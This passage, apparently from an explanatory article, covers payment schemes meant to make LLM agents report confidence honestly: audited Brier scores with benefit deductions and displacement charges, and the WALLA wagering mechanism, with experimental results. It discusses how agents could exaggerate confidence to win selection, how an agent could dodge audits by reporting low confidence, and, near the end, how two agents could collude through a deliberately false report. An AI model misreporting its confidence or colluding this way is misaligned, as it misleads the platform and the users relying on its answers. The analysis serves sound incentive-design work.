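The audits must also cover answers that the platform did not select, or an agent could avoid the score by reporting low confidence. The platform can audit those answers in this setup because every agent finishes its answer before reporting its confidence. This is harder when agents bid for work they haven't started, as in MarketBench, because the platform would have to pay some of the losing bidders to do the task anyway.

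Zhou and colleagues tested both remedies with models that could use the payoff calculator.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score, benefit deducted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| The same, with displacement charge and credit | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

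Deducting the benefit accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the displacement charge slightly further reduced the number of agents that crossed the cutoff, but the selection matched the honest one less often, perhaps because the more complicated rule was harder to follow. The calculator gave the models a table in which the honest report had the highest payoff, and they mostly picked that report. The researchers didn't test whether models would report honestly under these rules without the table.

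The charge is more useful when the platform's estimate of the benefit is wrong. In simulations where software chose each agent's best report, the remedies with and without the charge both always reproduced the honest selection if the platform knew the benefit exactly. When its estimate was off by 5%, the remedy with the charge reproduced that selection on only 46.5% of queries, compared with about 15% for the remedy without it.

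Exaggeration also made the results worse in the simulations. In a second task, six specialist agents diagnosed database faults and the system passed on two of their diagnoses. It met the benchmark's success criterion on 62.7% of faults with the Brier score alone and on 90.7% with the full set of payments. These agents always chose the report with the highest payoff, so the difference is probably larger than it would be with real models, which do so less reliably.

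### Staking on a prediction

Another approach is to make agents pay for influence. In a wagering mechanism, each model reports its probabilities and also stakes an amount on them, and the stake becomes its weight in the group's prediction. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, designed one for language models called WALLA. When the outcome is known, a model receives

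payout = w × (s − s_others − c × w)

Here w is the model's stake, s is its score under a proper scoring rule, s_others is a benchmark based on the other models' predictions, and c is a constant set by the operator. The model's own prediction affects only s, so an honest prediction maximizes its expected payout whatever the stake.

The last term limits the stake. If a model expects to beat the benchmark by an amount A, its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at

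w = A / (2c)

A model that expects to do worse than the benchmark should stake nothing. With c = 0.5 and an expected advantage of 0.10, the best stake is 0.10, which has an expected payout of 0.005. The expected payout falls to zero at a stake of 0.20 and to -0.015 at 0.30. Under an older wagering rule that WALLA modifies, a model should stake either nothing or the maximum, so its stake is a poor guide to how much weight the model deserves.

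A model also has to judge its advantage well. If one model predicts 90%, another predicts 60%, and each treats its own prediction as correct, both will calculate the same expected advantage over the other. Under a squared-error score, that advantage is the squared difference between the predictions, or 0.09. Both would stake the same amount, and the group's prediction would be a simple average. The stakes become informative only when models learn from experience which questions they predict better than the others do.

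Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small network for each model to set its stake. The network takes the model's internal activations as input and is trained on past payouts, while the model stays unchanged. The table compares the accuracy of the group's answers under four ways of weighting the models. The first test used four copies of Aloe, a medical model, and gave only one of them a relevant research abstract for each question. The other two tests used four different open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

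| Test | Equal weights | Token-probability confidence | WALLA stakes | Central network that reads all the models' activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, one informed copy | 71.7% | 79.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| MedMCQA, four models | 76.5% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU, four models | 85.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The stakes did almost as well as the central network, although no model had to share its activations with the operator. On MMLU, however, they were hardly better than ordinary confidence weights, and the best single model scored 87.2%.

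Stakes had the greatest advantage when better information made a model less sure. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions on which the private evidence often moves the correct probabilities closer to even. With four copies of Gemma 2, one of which saw the evidence, confidence weighting gave more weight to the three uninformed copies. The average error relative to the correct probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 44.0 with confidence weighting, 33.0 with a simple average and 8.7 with stakes.

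None of these tests included a model that tried to manipulate the system. The protection against dishonest predictions comes from the proof, and the experiments show only that the learned stakes work well as weights. An honest but overconfident model can still stake too much. Gemma 2 was badly overconfident on MedMCQA and lost money on average. Calibrating its predictions roughly halved the loss, so the payouts give a developer a reason to improve calibration.

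### Conditions for the guarantees

The proofs for both kinds of payment assume that an agent cares only about the payoffs in the formula. This is a serious limit for WALLA, which charges for influence without deducting any benefit that influence brings elsewhere. If each unit of stake were worth an extra b to a model's developer, the best stake would rise to (A + b)/(2c). With c = 0.5 and b = 0.10, a model with no advantage would stake 0.10. Its prediction would still be honest, but its weight would be too high. Zhou and colleagues' rules deduct such a benefit only if the platform knows its size. A platform can know the value of the credits it hands out, but probably not what a developer gains in reputation or future customers.

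The payments also work only if someone can determine whether an answer was right, at least for a random sample of answers. They therefore offer no protection on open-ended advice or unsettled questions, where training can't reward calibration directly either.

The agents also have to be indifferent to risk. Under the Brier score, a report of 50% earns the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so a risk-averse agent may move its reports toward 50%. Rare audits make this worse by raising the stakes on each audited answer.

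Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rules also don't prevent collusion. If one company owns both agents in the example, the agent with a belief of 0.60 can report 0.50. This worsens its Brier score by 0.01 but lowers its partner's displacement charge by 0.10, because that charge depends on the loser's report. The company therefore gains 0.09 from the dishonest report. The rules also treat the answers as fixed, so they don't cover an agent that switches to an answer that is easier to get approved.

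A simpler option is to give the report less influence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that when agents bid for tasks, the system consider each agent's success rate on similar tasks as well as its stated confidence. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction that adjusts bids to reflect verified competence and can fall back on the strongest agent when tasks differ too much from those used to fit the adjustment. If weights depend only on past results, like those described earlier for votes and debates, agents gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence. A correction applied to new reports, however, works only until agents change how they report.
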